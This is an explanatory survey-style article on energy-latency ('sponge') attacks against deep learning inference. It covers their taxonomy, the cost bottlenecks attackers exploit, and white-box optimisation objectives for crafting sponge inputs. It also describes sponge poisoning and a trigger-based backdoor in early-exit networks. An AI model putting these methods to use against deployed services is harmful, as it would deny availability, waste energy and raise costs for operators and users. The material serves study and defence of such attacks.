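# Energy-latency attacks on deep learning inference and their classification by attack stage, access and control

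## What energy-latency attacks are and how they differ from attacks on accuracy and privacy

An energy-latency attack aims to raise the energy or time a machine-learning model spends on an inference, the computation of an answer to one input. Whether the answer is correct often matters little to the attacker, who may want to slow a shared server until it is useless to its other customers, drain a phone's battery, or make a car's vision system react too late. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, gave the idea its best-known form. They presented sponge examples, inputs that soak up energy, as, to their knowledge, the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. ILFO, an attack on networks that can skip some of their own layers, dates from the same year. Such attacks have since also been called sponge attacks, latency attacks and slowdown attacks,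 and Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use the term "efficiency adversarial attacks".

The models are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the results, called activations. Training finds the weights. A program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and computes a gradient, which lists the direction and strength with which a small change in each weight would move the error. The program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process many thousands of times. Inference comes after training, when the model processes new inputs and the weights normally no longer change. Anyone who has the weights can also compute a gradient for the input, pixel by pixel, and many attackers use it to work out how to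 alter an image.

The arithmetic is heavy enough that companies run it on hardware accelerators, which are chips that specialise in bulk multiplication, such as GPUs, Google's TPUs, or custom chips (ASICs) built for this one job. Designers tune these chips for operations per watt on typical data, and some of the savings depend on the data. A chip may skip multiplications by zero, for instance. Two inputs of the same size can therefore differ widely in the energy and time they require. Shumailov and colleagues call the difference between average-case and worst-case energy use the energy gap, and attackers exploit this gap. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that most studies find inputs that require unusually large amounts of energy or time, without proving that these inputs are the worst case.

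### One classifier and three attackers

Computer security distinguishes three kinds of harm. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, integrity fails when someone makes a system produce wrong results, and availability fails when the system does not serve its users in time. Shumailov and colleagues use the definition of availability from the American standards institute NIST, "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Earlier research on neural network security dealt mostly with confidentiality and integrity. Work on availability could instead concern attacks that corrupt the training data so badly that the model becomes too inaccurate to use. An energy-latency attack may leave the model accurate enough to use but increase the energy or time it needs to run.

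Tests on a single image classifier can show the difference. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), reports its own tests of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries. Without an attack, the network labelled 94.49 per cent of the test pictures correctly and used an estimated 50.57 millijoules per picture on average.

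In an attack on accuracy, the attacker might alter a picture of a cat, too slightly for a person to see, so that the network labels it "lorry". To find such a change, the attacker tries to increase the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The attack succeeds when the network's label changes. The victim notices the wrong labels, at least where somebody can check them against the truth.

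A privacy attack may not require any change to the image. In membership inference, a common privacy attack, the attacker already has the image and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples from their training data, so the attacker submits the image and guesses from the score. The attack succeeds if such guesses are right more often than chance. The query looks ordinary, and the model returns a correct answer.

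The energy-latency attacker wants neither a wrong label nor a secret. If the chip skips multiplications by zero, every activation that is not zero means work the chip cannot skip, so the attacker looks for a picture that leaves as few zeros as possible inside the network. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write out the objective that Krithivasan and colleagues used for such an attack in 2020. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the picture *x* that maximises

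$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert a^{(l)}(x)\rVert_0 \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{loss}(x,y)$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *y* is the correct label, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the average number of non-zero activations per layer *l*. The second term is the loss that an accuracy attacker tries to increase, which this attacker subtracts in order to keep it low. The attack's success is measured as a ratio of energy use or latency. The victim still gets the label "cat", but the chip does slightly more work to produce it.

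Attacks on accuracy, privacy and energy or latency can use many of the same methods. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that many existing attacks on accuracy become energy-latency attacks once the attacker changes the objective. However, the attacker then needs to know more about the system. An attacker can flip a label using only the model's output, but to increase energy use or latency, it helps to know which step of the computation uses a lot of energy or time and, if the attack targets zero-skipping, whether the hardware skips zeros at all.

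### Why the answer can stay correct

A classifier's label depends only on which output score is highest, and many different patterns of internal activations, some sparse and some dense with non-zero values, can produce the same label. The energy and time needed for inference depend on all the computation leading to those scores, so an attacker can increase energy use or latency without changing the label.

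Energy-latency attacks do not always preserve the predicted label. For images, the original sponge examples of Shumailov and colleagues were optimised for density or energy, with no term for the label, and the resulting images look artificial and have no correct label to preserve. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes these examples as maximising the resources used by a pass through the network while preserving the predicted class, but Krithivasan and colleagues added the label term later. Even with that term, accuracy can fall sharply. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues reran this attack, accuracy fell from 94.49 to 80.24 per cent on ResNet-18 and from 94.35 to 21.39 per cent on MobileNet-V2, a network for phones, and anyone monitoring accuracy would notice the second drop.

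Other attacks leave accuracy almost unchanged. In sponge poisoning, the attacker tampers with training so that the model uses more energy on ordinary inputs. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured 94.41 per cent accuracy on a poisoned ResNet-18, a loss of less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the estimated energy rose from 50.57 to 50.88 millijoules, only about 0.6 per cent. An operator who tests only accuracy would not detect this rise, or a larger one that did not change the predicted labels.

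Gu and colleagues conclude that monitoring only task quality, such as the share of correct labels or the share of objects a detector finds, may miss an attack that mainly increases energy use or latency. Other signals are also needed, such as running time, repetition in the output, or unusual inputs. The model's own confidence is a less reliable signal. When Shumailov and colleagues attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, it turned 50-character inputs into obviously wrong translations thousands of characters long, yet still gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

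### Costly requests instead of many requests

Denial-of-service attacks on computer networks usually work by flooding. The attacker sends more requests than the server can handle, or ties up all its connections, and the operator responds by limiting how many requests each customer may send, filtering out malformed traffic and keeping capacity in reserve. An energy-latency attacker makes each request use more energy or take longer to process, without having to send more requests. Each request is well formed and of ordinary size, so it passes filters that count requests or measure their length. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the rate limits common on commercial services are not enough to protect the model behind them.

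Gu and colleagues place energy-latency attacks in an older family, algorithmic-complexity attacks. For example, a programmer may store records in a table that is fast for typical entries but very slow for a few unlucky combinations, and an attacker who knows the method can send exactly those combinations. Neural networks have the same gap between typical and worst-case inputs, although the slow computation is trained rather than written by hand. Shumailov and colleagues observe that a provider who knows the average cost of a query can charge a flat price for each one. An attacker can then send the most expensive queries for the same price that other users pay for ordinary ones.

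The contrast holds for the finished input but less well for the search that produces it. Shumailov and colleagues sent about 200,000 queries to the Azure service during their experiments, which they paid for and reported to Microsoft. An operator might notice that many queries even if each one looked harmless. An attacker who has found a good sponge example can also send it repeatedly, which multiplies the effects of the two kinds of attack.

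Gu and colleagues also exclude very large inputs and naturally hard inputs from the core mechanism, since these raise energy use or latency without any such trick. In practice, the line between naturally hard inputs and attacks is blurred. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that pictures with large flat surfaces leave unusually many non-zero activations in a classifier. One of their two strategies is to pick such photographs from an existing collection. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues count this as an attack, and judged by the attacker's intention it is one, even though the photographs are unaltered.

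### The amplification factor

The usual measure of success is the amplification factor, the cost under attack divided by the cost of a comparable harmless input. The ASIC simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built to estimate energy on a chip that skips zeros supplies figures for two very different models, an English-to-German translator with inputs of 15 characters and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

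Translator: 48,446 mJ ÷ 1,572 mJ ≈ 30.8

Classifier: 53.36 mJ ÷ 51.75 mJ ≈ 1.03

A factor of 1 means no change, so the classifier's 1.03 is a 3 per cent increase. A customer limited to 100 requests a minute can make the translator do as much work each minute as about 3,080 ordinary requests would.

Gu and colleagues count harmless inputs as comparable if they match the attacking input in model, settings, batch size, hardware and load. They divide the attacking input's resource use by the median for a set of these inputs, which they want the researcher to fix beforehand. If the attacker altered a particular harmless input, the resource use of that original input replaces the median. The researcher must not choose the comparison based on the length of the attacked output, because the attack would then influence the denominator. The two quotients above apply the same idea more loosely, comparing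 sponge examples with natural inputs from a test collection.

Gu and colleagues also ask researchers to report the baseline itself whenever it is very small. In the field's most quoted result, Shumailov and colleagues raised the response time of the Azure translator by a factor of 6,000, from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The factor is so large mostly because the baseline was only 1 millisecond. The 6-second response time is what matters to the operator, and for somebody waiting for a translation it is a nuisance.

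The factor should also be labelled as energy or time, because the two usually rise together but by different amounts. When Shumailov and colleagues fed 50-character sponge examples to RoBERTa, a language model, on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, GPU energy rose by a factor of 2.06 and time by a factor of only 1.27. Reported figures can also differ between accounts of the same work. In an October 2020 talk, Shumailov put the increase in energy at 10 to 200 times; in the May 2021 version of the paper, the increase for language models frequently reaches about 30 times.

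### Three questions and four classes

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues posted their survey as a preprint in March 2025, but Gu and colleagues date it 2026, which suggests a later published version. The survey adopts the scheme that researchers already used for attacks on accuracy and privacy. It first separates energy-latency attacks from the others by the attacker's objective, then classifies them by the stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's access to the model, and how much of the training the attacker controls.

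At the inference stage, the attacker manipulates the model's inputs without changing the model. The training stage covers everything up to deployment, including edits to the weights of a model that someone else has already trained. White-box access means complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights. Black-box access means little or no such knowledge, so the attacker typically has only the model's outputs or response times to work with. The general scheme has a grey-box class in between, but the survey's main table lists no attacks in that class. An attacker has full control when the victim outsources all of the training to them. An attacker with partial control can reach only some of the data or part of the process, as a participant can in federated learning, where many parties train one model together and each keeps its own data.

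The survey divides attacks first by stage, then divides inference-stage attacks by the attacker's access to the model and training-stage attacks by the attacker's control over training. This gives four classes, rather than the eight that would result from applying all three two-way divisions to every attack. Omitting the third criterion makes some sense when its value is obvious. An attacker who only sends inputs has no control over training, and one who runs the whole training process knows the weights. Access is not obvious when control is partial, since someone who slips a few images into a training set may know a great deal about the model or nothing at all.

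DeepSloth is an example of a white-box attack at the inference stage. It targets networks with early exits, which are points where the network can stop once its prediction is confident enough, and perturbs a picture so that the network continues to later layers. The black-box counterpart is the attack on the Azure translator, in which Shumailov and colleagues evolved increasingly effective inputs using only response times. Sponge poisoning is the standard example of full control. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* to increase the energy and time needed to process every input. EfficFrog is an example of partial control, in which the attacker uses part of the training data to plant a backdoor that makes the early exits fail only on pictures containing a hidden trigger.

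The four classes differ greatly in size. The main table in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues covers 25 works, 19 of them at the inference stage. Of those 19, 16 are white-box only, two are black-box only, and *Sponge Examples* is both. Of the six at the training stage, four assume full control and two assume partial control. Of the two partial-control attacks, only EfficFrog targets inference; the other increases the resources used in training but not in inference. Some classifications are open to dispute. Cinà and colleagues maintain that sponge poisoning works even if the attacker controls only a few of the model's updates, which sounds like partial control, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found the attacker's privileges ambiguous and classified the attack as full control.

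## What makes one inference cost more than another

A classifier such as ResNet-18 runs every picture through the same layers, so one might expect every picture to cost the same. On simple hardware it nearly does. Costs start to vary when engineers add shortcuts that save work on easy inputs, or when the amount of work depends on the model's own output. Rathnasuriya and colleagues distinguish the computation within one pass through the network, the number of passes, and the number of results that later steps must process. As a sum:

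$$\text{cost}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t+p(n)$$

Here *T* is the number of passes, *c<sub>t</sub>* is the cost of pass *t*, and *p(n)* is the cost of processing *n* results afterwards. A plain image classifier makes one pass and returns one label, so only the cost of that pass can vary. An object detector also makes one pass but may produce thousands of results that a program must sort through. For a text generator, *T* can range from one to many thousands.

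Cost can mean energy or time. Shumailov and colleagues connect the two with a standard formula for chips, here slightly simplified:

$$E=(P_{\text{static}}+\alpha\,C\,V^2 f)\times t$$

Static power is what the chip draws whenever it is on. The power for switching circuits depends on their capacitance *C*, the voltage *V*, the clock frequency *f* and the activity ratio α, roughly the share of the circuitry that switches in each cycle. An input can raise α by making more circuits switch, or raise the time *t* by needing more steps. A chip that gets too hot also lowers its clock frequency, so using more energy can also slow inference.

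### Zeros that a chip can skip

A chip that skips multiplications by zero can also avoid fetching the weight from memory. The zeros come mainly from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Cinà and colleagues cite a finding by Albericio and colleagues that 44 per cent of the operations in the networks they examined involved a zero. A chip that skipped all of these with no overhead would run 1/0.56, or about 1.79, times as fast. Cnvlutin, the accelerator that Albericio and colleagues designed to skip them, ran 1.37 times as fast.

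The number of zeros depends on the picture, for reasons that Müller and Quiring work out in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. In many classifiers, three operations follow one another. A convolution slides a small pattern, such as an edge, across the picture and returns large values where the pattern fits. Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales these values with constants left over from training, and ReLU removes whatever is still negative. A value survives if it exceeds the threshold

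$$\theta=\mu-\frac{\beta s}{\gamma}$$

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation that the network recorded in training, and β and γ are the learned shift and scale (with γ positive). Suppose μ = 0, *s* = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.1, so that the threshold is −0.1. On a blank wall, the edge filter might return values between −0.05 and 0.05, and all of them survive. On foliage, the values might spread evenly from −2 to 2, and nearly half become zero. Müller and Quiring found that the thresholds in common networks are more often negative than positive, which is why flat pictures tend to produce dense activations. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the average share of non-zero values after ReLU was 0.592 in ResNet-18 and 0.397 in DenseNet-161, another image classifier.

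There is a simple limit on how much an attacker can gain from removing zeros. Let *D* be the energy of an inference when the chip skips nothing, and let an ordinary input use *rD*, where *r* is less than 1. An input without a single zero uses *D* at most, so the amplification factor cannot exceed

$$\frac{D}{rD}=\frac{1}{r}$$

If skipping reduces energy use to 60 per cent of that of dense computation, no input can raise it by a factor of more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Cinà and colleagues estimated this ratio, *r*, for two classifiers on three image datasets, using the chip simulator from *Sponge Examples*. Their values for untampered networks range from 0.627 to 0.767, which limits the increase to a factor of between 1.59 and 1.30. The bound assumes that the network and input size stay the same and that the skipping mechanism itself uses no energy. Since *r* is an average over ordinary images,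 an attacker who starts from an unusually sparse image could raise its energy use by a slightly larger factor.

The bound is awkward for designers because a more effective shortcut leaves a larger gap between normal and worst-case energy use. If a chip cuts energy use to a tenth of what dense computation needs, a hostile input can raise it tenfold.

### Why ordinary GPUs gain little from zeros

Very few GPU programs skip zeros in the activations. A fast matrix multiplication moves dense blocks of numbers into the chip's quickest memory and feeds them to Tensor Cores, the units that supply most of a modern NVIDIA GPU's arithmetic. Scattered zeros break up these blocks and usually rule out the Tensor Cores, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), so multiplying everything, zeros included, is almost always faster. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse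 Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that GPU threads execute in lockstep, so a thread that skips a zero has to idle while neighbouring threads multiply.

NVIDIA sells GPUs with Sparse Tensor Cores, which can double the peak rate of multiplication. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), these units need a regular pattern of two zeros in every group of four numbers, which engineers normally impose on the weights. The weights are the same for every input, so an attacker who controls only the input cannot reduce this saving. Zeros that depend on the input are harder to use because the hardware has to find them while it runs. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), mainly ASICs and reconfigurable chips called FPGAs can do this, though special software achieves part of the gain on CPUs and GPUs.

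Most current language models have no such zeros anyway. Their designers have largely replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU, which turns −1 into about −0.27 rather than into zero. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, try to bring the zeros back. They swap the function partway through training and penalise non-zero values until about 90 per cent of the values in question are zero. These values act as gates in the feed-forward block, a part of each layer with three large matrices of equal size. The computer must multiply by one matrix in full to find out where the zeros are, and can then skip parts of the other two. For a share *s* of zeros, the number of operations falls by a factor of

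$$\frac{3}{3-2s}$$

That gives a factor of 2.5 when 90 per cent of the gates are zero, and never more than 3. Lomeli and colleagues made these blocks 2.06 times as fast with purpose-written GPU programs. In principle, a hostile input that made every gate nonzero could undo the whole gain. The calculation assumes one input at a time. A server that processes 16 requests together can leave a weight unread only if its gate is zero for all 16, which would be true of only about 19 per cent of the gates if the zeros fell independently.

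Energy can still vary on a GPU that skips nothing. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports measurements by Gregersen and colleagues in which different matrix values changed an A100's power by nearly 40 per cent, while the running time stayed the same to the microsecond. According to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), power depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. In the formula above, such changes raise α but do not affect *t*. Both groups used matrices constructed for the test, so their figures give little indication of how much real pictures or sentences could change a GPU's power.

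### Layers, tokens and experts that a network can leave out

Conditional computation means that the network itself determines, for each input, which of its parts to run. In a network with early exits, a small classifier sits after each of several blocks of layers, and inference stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, say 0.9. Take four equally expensive blocks. If half of all ordinary pictures leave after one block, 30 per cent after two and the rest after all four, the average is

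$$0.5\times1+0.3\times2+0.2\times4=1.9\ \text{blocks}$$

No picture can use more than four blocks, so the maximum ratio is 4/1.9, or about 2.1. The small classifiers also add computation, and an input that fails at every exit goes through all of them. Gu and colleagues point out that such a network can need more computation than one without exits.

Other networks skip individual layers. A gate before each layer determines whether it runs, and the total computation is the sum over the layers that run. If ordinary inputs open 30 of 50 gates and every layer takes the same amount of computation, an attack can again multiply the total by at most 1.67.

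A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats each one as a token. Some vision transformers save work by pruning tokens that seem uninformative. Part of the work is proportional to the number of tokens. Another part, attention, relates every token to every token, including itself, so it grows with the square of that number. A picture of 196 tokens has 38,416 such relations. Dropping half the tokens leaves 9,604 relations, a quarter as many. An input whose tokens all seem informative gets none of this saving.

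A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small layer called the router that assigns each token to a few of them. In the usual design, each token uses the same number of experts, so the total arithmetic does not depend on the input, but the input can affect how evenly the work is spread across the experts. Suppose eight experts run on eight chips, one per chip, and every token goes to two experts. A batch of 800 tokens then creates 1,600 assignments, or 200 per chip if they are spread evenly. If all 800 tokens go to the same two experts, two chips process 800 each while the other six are idle, and the step takes four times as long. In general, with one expert per chip, the maximum slowdown for this step is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses.

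Neural ODEs are an exception. These networks treat the computation as a continuous curve, which a numerical solver follows in steps. The solver takes smaller steps where the curve is harder to follow. Covering an interval of length 1 takes 10 steps of size 0.1 but 100 steps of size 0.01. The ceiling on computation depends on the smallest step, or the largest number of steps, that the operator allows.

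### Candidate boxes in object detection

An object detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, often dozens around a single car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces these to one box per object. The program drops boxes with low confidence and sorts the rest. It keeps the most confident box and deletes any others that overlap it too much. It repeats this with the most confident box left until every box has been kept or deleted. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 square units each that share 60 units have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43.

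A hundred boxes around one car may need only 99 comparisons, because the best box eliminates all the others at once. If the boxes barely overlap, none of them drops out and the program compares every pair:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Comparing every pair of boxes takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 49,995,000 for 10,000, so 100 times as many boxes require 10,100 times as many comparisons. Running time usually grows more slowly, because a GPU carries out many comparisons in parallel and NMS is only one step in the detector.

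In practice, the number of boxes has an upper limit. Gu and colleagues cite figures from EVADE, an evaluation framework by Monteuuis and colleagues, for two models in the widely used YOLO family of detectors. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, which means about 312 million and 32 million comparisons, respectively, in the worst case. The NMS function in the Ultralytics software accepts up to 30,000 candidates, so its limit never affects either model. The software also returns at most 300 detections by default, but it applies this limit after the comparisons, so the limit doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

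A limit on detections reduces the work of the program that runs next, which in a car is often a tracker. The tracker matches the boxes in each video frame to objects from earlier frames. With *M* known objects and *N* new boxes, it fills in a table of *M* × *N* possible matches. For 20 known objects, the table has 400 entries with 20 new boxes and 6,000 with 300. A tracker also keeps unmatched objects for a while in case they reappear. If it keeps them for 30 frames, up to 9,000 false objects can accumulate, and the table can grow to 2.7 million entries even with a limit of 300 boxes per frame. Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, work without NMS and produce a constant number of predictions, which keeps the detector's own computation steady but not the tracker's.

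### The number of tokens in a text

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words and word fragments. Common words often become a single token, while rare ones are split into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "athazagoraphobia", whose 16 letters become 4 tokens. A single typing error raises the count to 7, and a string of the same length made of letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens. Going from 4 tokens to 16 quadruples the work in the parts of the model that process each token separately. Where attention relates all tokens to each other, the number of relations rises from 16 to 256.

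Many current tokenizers encode text that their vocabulary doesn't cover as single bytes. Such a tokenizer cannot produce more tokens than the text has bytes, so it produces at most one token per unaccented Latin letter and up to four per character in some other scripts. English averages roughly four characters per token, so a text in unaccented Latin letters can produce at most about four times as many tokens as ordinary English of the same length.

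Ordinary users run into the same effect without intending any attack, because some languages need more tokens than others to express the same meaning. The tokenization premium is the number of tokens a sentence needs in some language divided by the number for its English translation. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports that Petrov and colleagues found token counts that varied between languages by factors of 2 to 15. These comparisons hold the meaning constant rather than the number of characters, so they do not measure the same gap as the 16-letter word. According to the cost model in *The African Language Tax* (2026), the bill for a customer who pays per token rises almost exactly in proportion to the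 premium.

A low token count can also be misleading. The multilingual BERT tokenizer uses less than half as many tokens for Shan as for English, but this does not necessarily mean it encodes Shan more efficiently. *Inherited Weights* (2026) warns that a tokenizer that does not cover a script may replace long stretches of text with one "unknown" token, which lowers the count by discarding the text.

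### Generation until an end token or a limit

A model that writes text produces one token per pass, also called a decoder step. The program appends each new token to the text and runs the model again until the model outputs the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or the output reaches a length limit in the settings. The number of passes depends on what the model writes, so nobody knows it in advance. A 500-token answer needs 20 times as many passes as a 25-token answer.

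The cost may rise by more than 20 times, because later steps are also more expensive. The program stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in what engineers call the key-value cache, so it need not recompute them, but each new token must still attend to all the earlier ones. Count one unit of attention work for every token in the text at each step, including the newest. After a prompt of *n* tokens, an output of *m* tokens then requires

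$$nm+\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

units. For a prompt of 100 tokens this comes to 2,825 units with 25 output tokens and 175,250 units with 500, which is 62 times as many. The rest of each step, mainly reading the model's weights from memory, costs about the same every time. The true factor therefore lies somewhere between 20 and 62, and nearer to 20 for short texts on large models.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generate those steps in the same loop. Each reasoning token needs its own pass, so a short answer can follow thousands of passes whose output the user may never see.

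### Fixed and configured ceilings

A fixed ceiling comes from the design of the network, the tokenizer or the chip. For example, no input can make ResNet-18 run more layers than it has. An operator sets a configured ceiling when deploying the model, and another operator may set it ten times as high for the same model. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) has both kinds. The detector's design limits how many boxes it can propose, while the confidence threshold and the software's own limits determine how many the program compares.

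| Bottleneck | Ceiling relative to an ordinary input | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped zeros | 1/*r*: 1.67 times the energy if *r* = 0.6 | Network and chip |
| Early exits | All blocks ÷ usual blocks: 2.1 in the example | Network |
| Expert routing | Experts ÷ experts per token: 4 times the duration of the step | Network and its distribution over chips |
| Tokens per text | About 4 times the tokens for plain Latin letters | Tokenizer |
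| NMS | About 63,000 times the comparisons for 25,000 boxes instead of 100 | Detector design and settings |
| Text generation | Output limit ÷ usual length: 20 times the steps for 500 tokens instead of 25 | Settings |

The ratios measure different things. The very large figure for NMS applies to one step that may take up a small part of the total time, while extra decoder steps repeat nearly the whole computation. The NMS figure therefore does not make detectors the most exposed systems.

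Text generators are more exposed than image classifiers largely because their operators have good reason to allow long outputs. A translation service that usually returns 25 tokens must also handle long paragraphs, and a low limit would cut those translations short. Gu and colleagues cite a count from the study that introduced NMTSloth, an attack on translation systems. In that count, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face had a maximum output length between 500 and 600 tokens, far above their typical outputs. An image classifier needs no such allowance because it processes every image in a single pass.

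Hardware widens the difference, because an extra decoder step takes time and energy on any machine, but the 1.67 in the table applies only to a chip that skips zeros. On an ordinary GPU, the same image would gain the attacker almost nothing.

The exposure comes from the generation loop, not from processing language. RoBERTa reads a sentence and returns a label without such a loop, so an attacker can increase its computation mainly by adding input tokens. An image-captioning model generates text in a loop, and an attacker can use a picture to keep it running until it reaches its output limit.

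## Inference-stage attacks with white-box access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and all its weights, so they can run their own copy, read every activation and compute gradients. In the white-box setting of Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker can also submit inputs to the victim, but cannot reprogram the hardware or change its settings. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) also give the attacker the training data in *A Panda?*, a study of early exits that introduced the DeepSloth attack.

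Many operators run public models, so an attacker who finds out which one a service uses can download the weights. The attacker must still get the altered input to the victim. Hong and colleagues suggest compromising the camera that supplies the images.

### Following the gradient of the cost

White-box attacks on accuracy are hard to adapt to increase energy use or latency because the quantity to maximize is usually a count, such as the number of layers that run or the number of boxes that reach NMS, and a count has no useful gradient. If a tiny change to a pixel leaves the number of active layers at 30, the slope is zero and the attacker can't tell which pixel to change next.

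The attacker therefore replaces the count with a smooth quantity that tends to rise with it. Take a layer that runs when its gate exceeds 0.5. After a tiny change to the picture, the gate may go from 0.41 to 0.42. The layer still doesn't run, but the attacker now knows that the change helped. In general form, the attacker looks for a change δ to the input *x* that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\hat C(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta,\,y_0)\qquad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

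*Ĉ* is a smooth approximation of the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and ε limits the size of the change δ. The loss is small when the network still gives the label *y*<sub>0</sub> that it gave the unaltered input, and λ sets the weight of this loss. An attacker who doesn't need stealth can set λ to zero and drop the limit on δ. The program computes the gradient with respect to the input, moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, shrinks δ if it exceeds the limit, and repeats.

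Researchers measure the size of the change in different ways. Hong and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020) limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, to 0.9 for small pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that length spread evenly across them would alter each by 0.9/√3,072 ≈ 0.016, or about 4 brightness steps.

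### Filling in the zeros

For image classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues chose the size of the activations as their stand-in. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to minimise

$$-\sum_{l}\lVert a_l\rVert_2$$

where *a<sub>l</sub>* is the list of activations in layer *l* and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of their squares. The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues writes this objective with a count of non-zero values instead, which is what the attackers were after but not what their program optimised. The two can disagree. Four activations of 3, 0, 0 and 0 have a norm of 3. Four activations of 1 have a norm of only 2, though they leave a zero-skipping chip nothing to skip. An optimiser that follows the norm may therefore make large activations larger and leave the zeros alone.

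On the simulated chip, the gradient attack raised energy use over natural photographs by only 1.2 per cent (DenseNet-201) to 3.6 per cent (DenseNet-121). There was little room for an increase. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-18 already used 87.1 per cent of the energy it would use on a chip without energy-saving optimisations. The attack raised this to 89.9 per cent, which undid about a fifth of the saving. On DenseNet-201, a genetic search that needs no gradient did slightly better than the gradient attack. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* describes simpler attacks that have similar effects and need a fraction of the computing time, so full access to the weights seems to help the attacker rather little here.

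Krithivasan and colleagues found a better stand-in. They pass each activation *a* through the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, and add up the results:

$$E(x)=\sum_{l}W_l\sum_{n}\tanh(\beta\,a_{l,n})$$

The parameter β sets how closely the curve approximates a step from 0 to 1. With β = 20, an activation of 0 counts as 0, one of 0.01 as 0.20, one of 0.05 as 0.76 and one of 0.1 as 0.96. Raising an activation beyond 0.1 adds almost nothing to the objective, so the optimiser raises the small ones instead. An attacker who knows the target chip can use *W<sub>l</sub>* to give more weight to layers that take more time or energy on it.

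In standard deep learning software, a value that ReLU has set to zero passes no gradient back, so the attack can't directly increase it. The attack can increase small positive values, and this is likely to turn some of the zeros positive too, because neighbouring values share filters and pixels. Krithivasan and colleagues report that the values before ReLU shift upwards. The values stay small, which they think helps to preserve the label.

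The full objective adds a penalty if the network no longer gives its original label. The attacker uses that label even if it was wrong, to avoid any visible change in behaviour. (The survey uses the true label, and in one of its two versions of the formula the penalty has the opposite sign, which would reward a wrong answer.) The penalty barely weakens the attack. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, an attack without it divided the share of zeros by 1.85 and reduced accuracy by 70 per cent. With a modest weight on the penalty, the attack divided the share of zeros by 1.83 and did not reduce accuracy.

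Krithivasan and colleagues tested four classifiers, the largest of them VGG16 on ImageNet, using a simulator of the Cnvlutin accelerator. They ran the attack once with a limit on the size of the change to each image and once without. They justified the unlimited version by arguing that nobody looks at the pictures a self-driving car takes. The table gives the averages, with the range over the four networks in brackets.

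| Measure | Limited change | Unlimited change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros divided by | 1.25 (1.16–1.52) | 1.70 (1.55–1.82) |
| Time multiplied by | 1.19 (1.12–1.43) | 1.48 (1.37–1.59) |
| Energy × time multiplied by | 1.32 (1.18–1.67) | 1.79 (1.51–1.99) |

The last row multiplies energy by time, which exaggerates the attack's effect because slower inference raises both. After dividing by the increase in time, energy rose by roughly 11 per cent for the limited change and 21 per cent for the unlimited one. That is still far more than Shumailov and colleagues found, but the two groups used different networks and simulated chips, and between 48 and 74 per cent of the activations in these four networks were zero before the attack. On SparCE, a simulated general-purpose processor that saves less by skipping zeros, the slowdown was 4 to 14 per cent.

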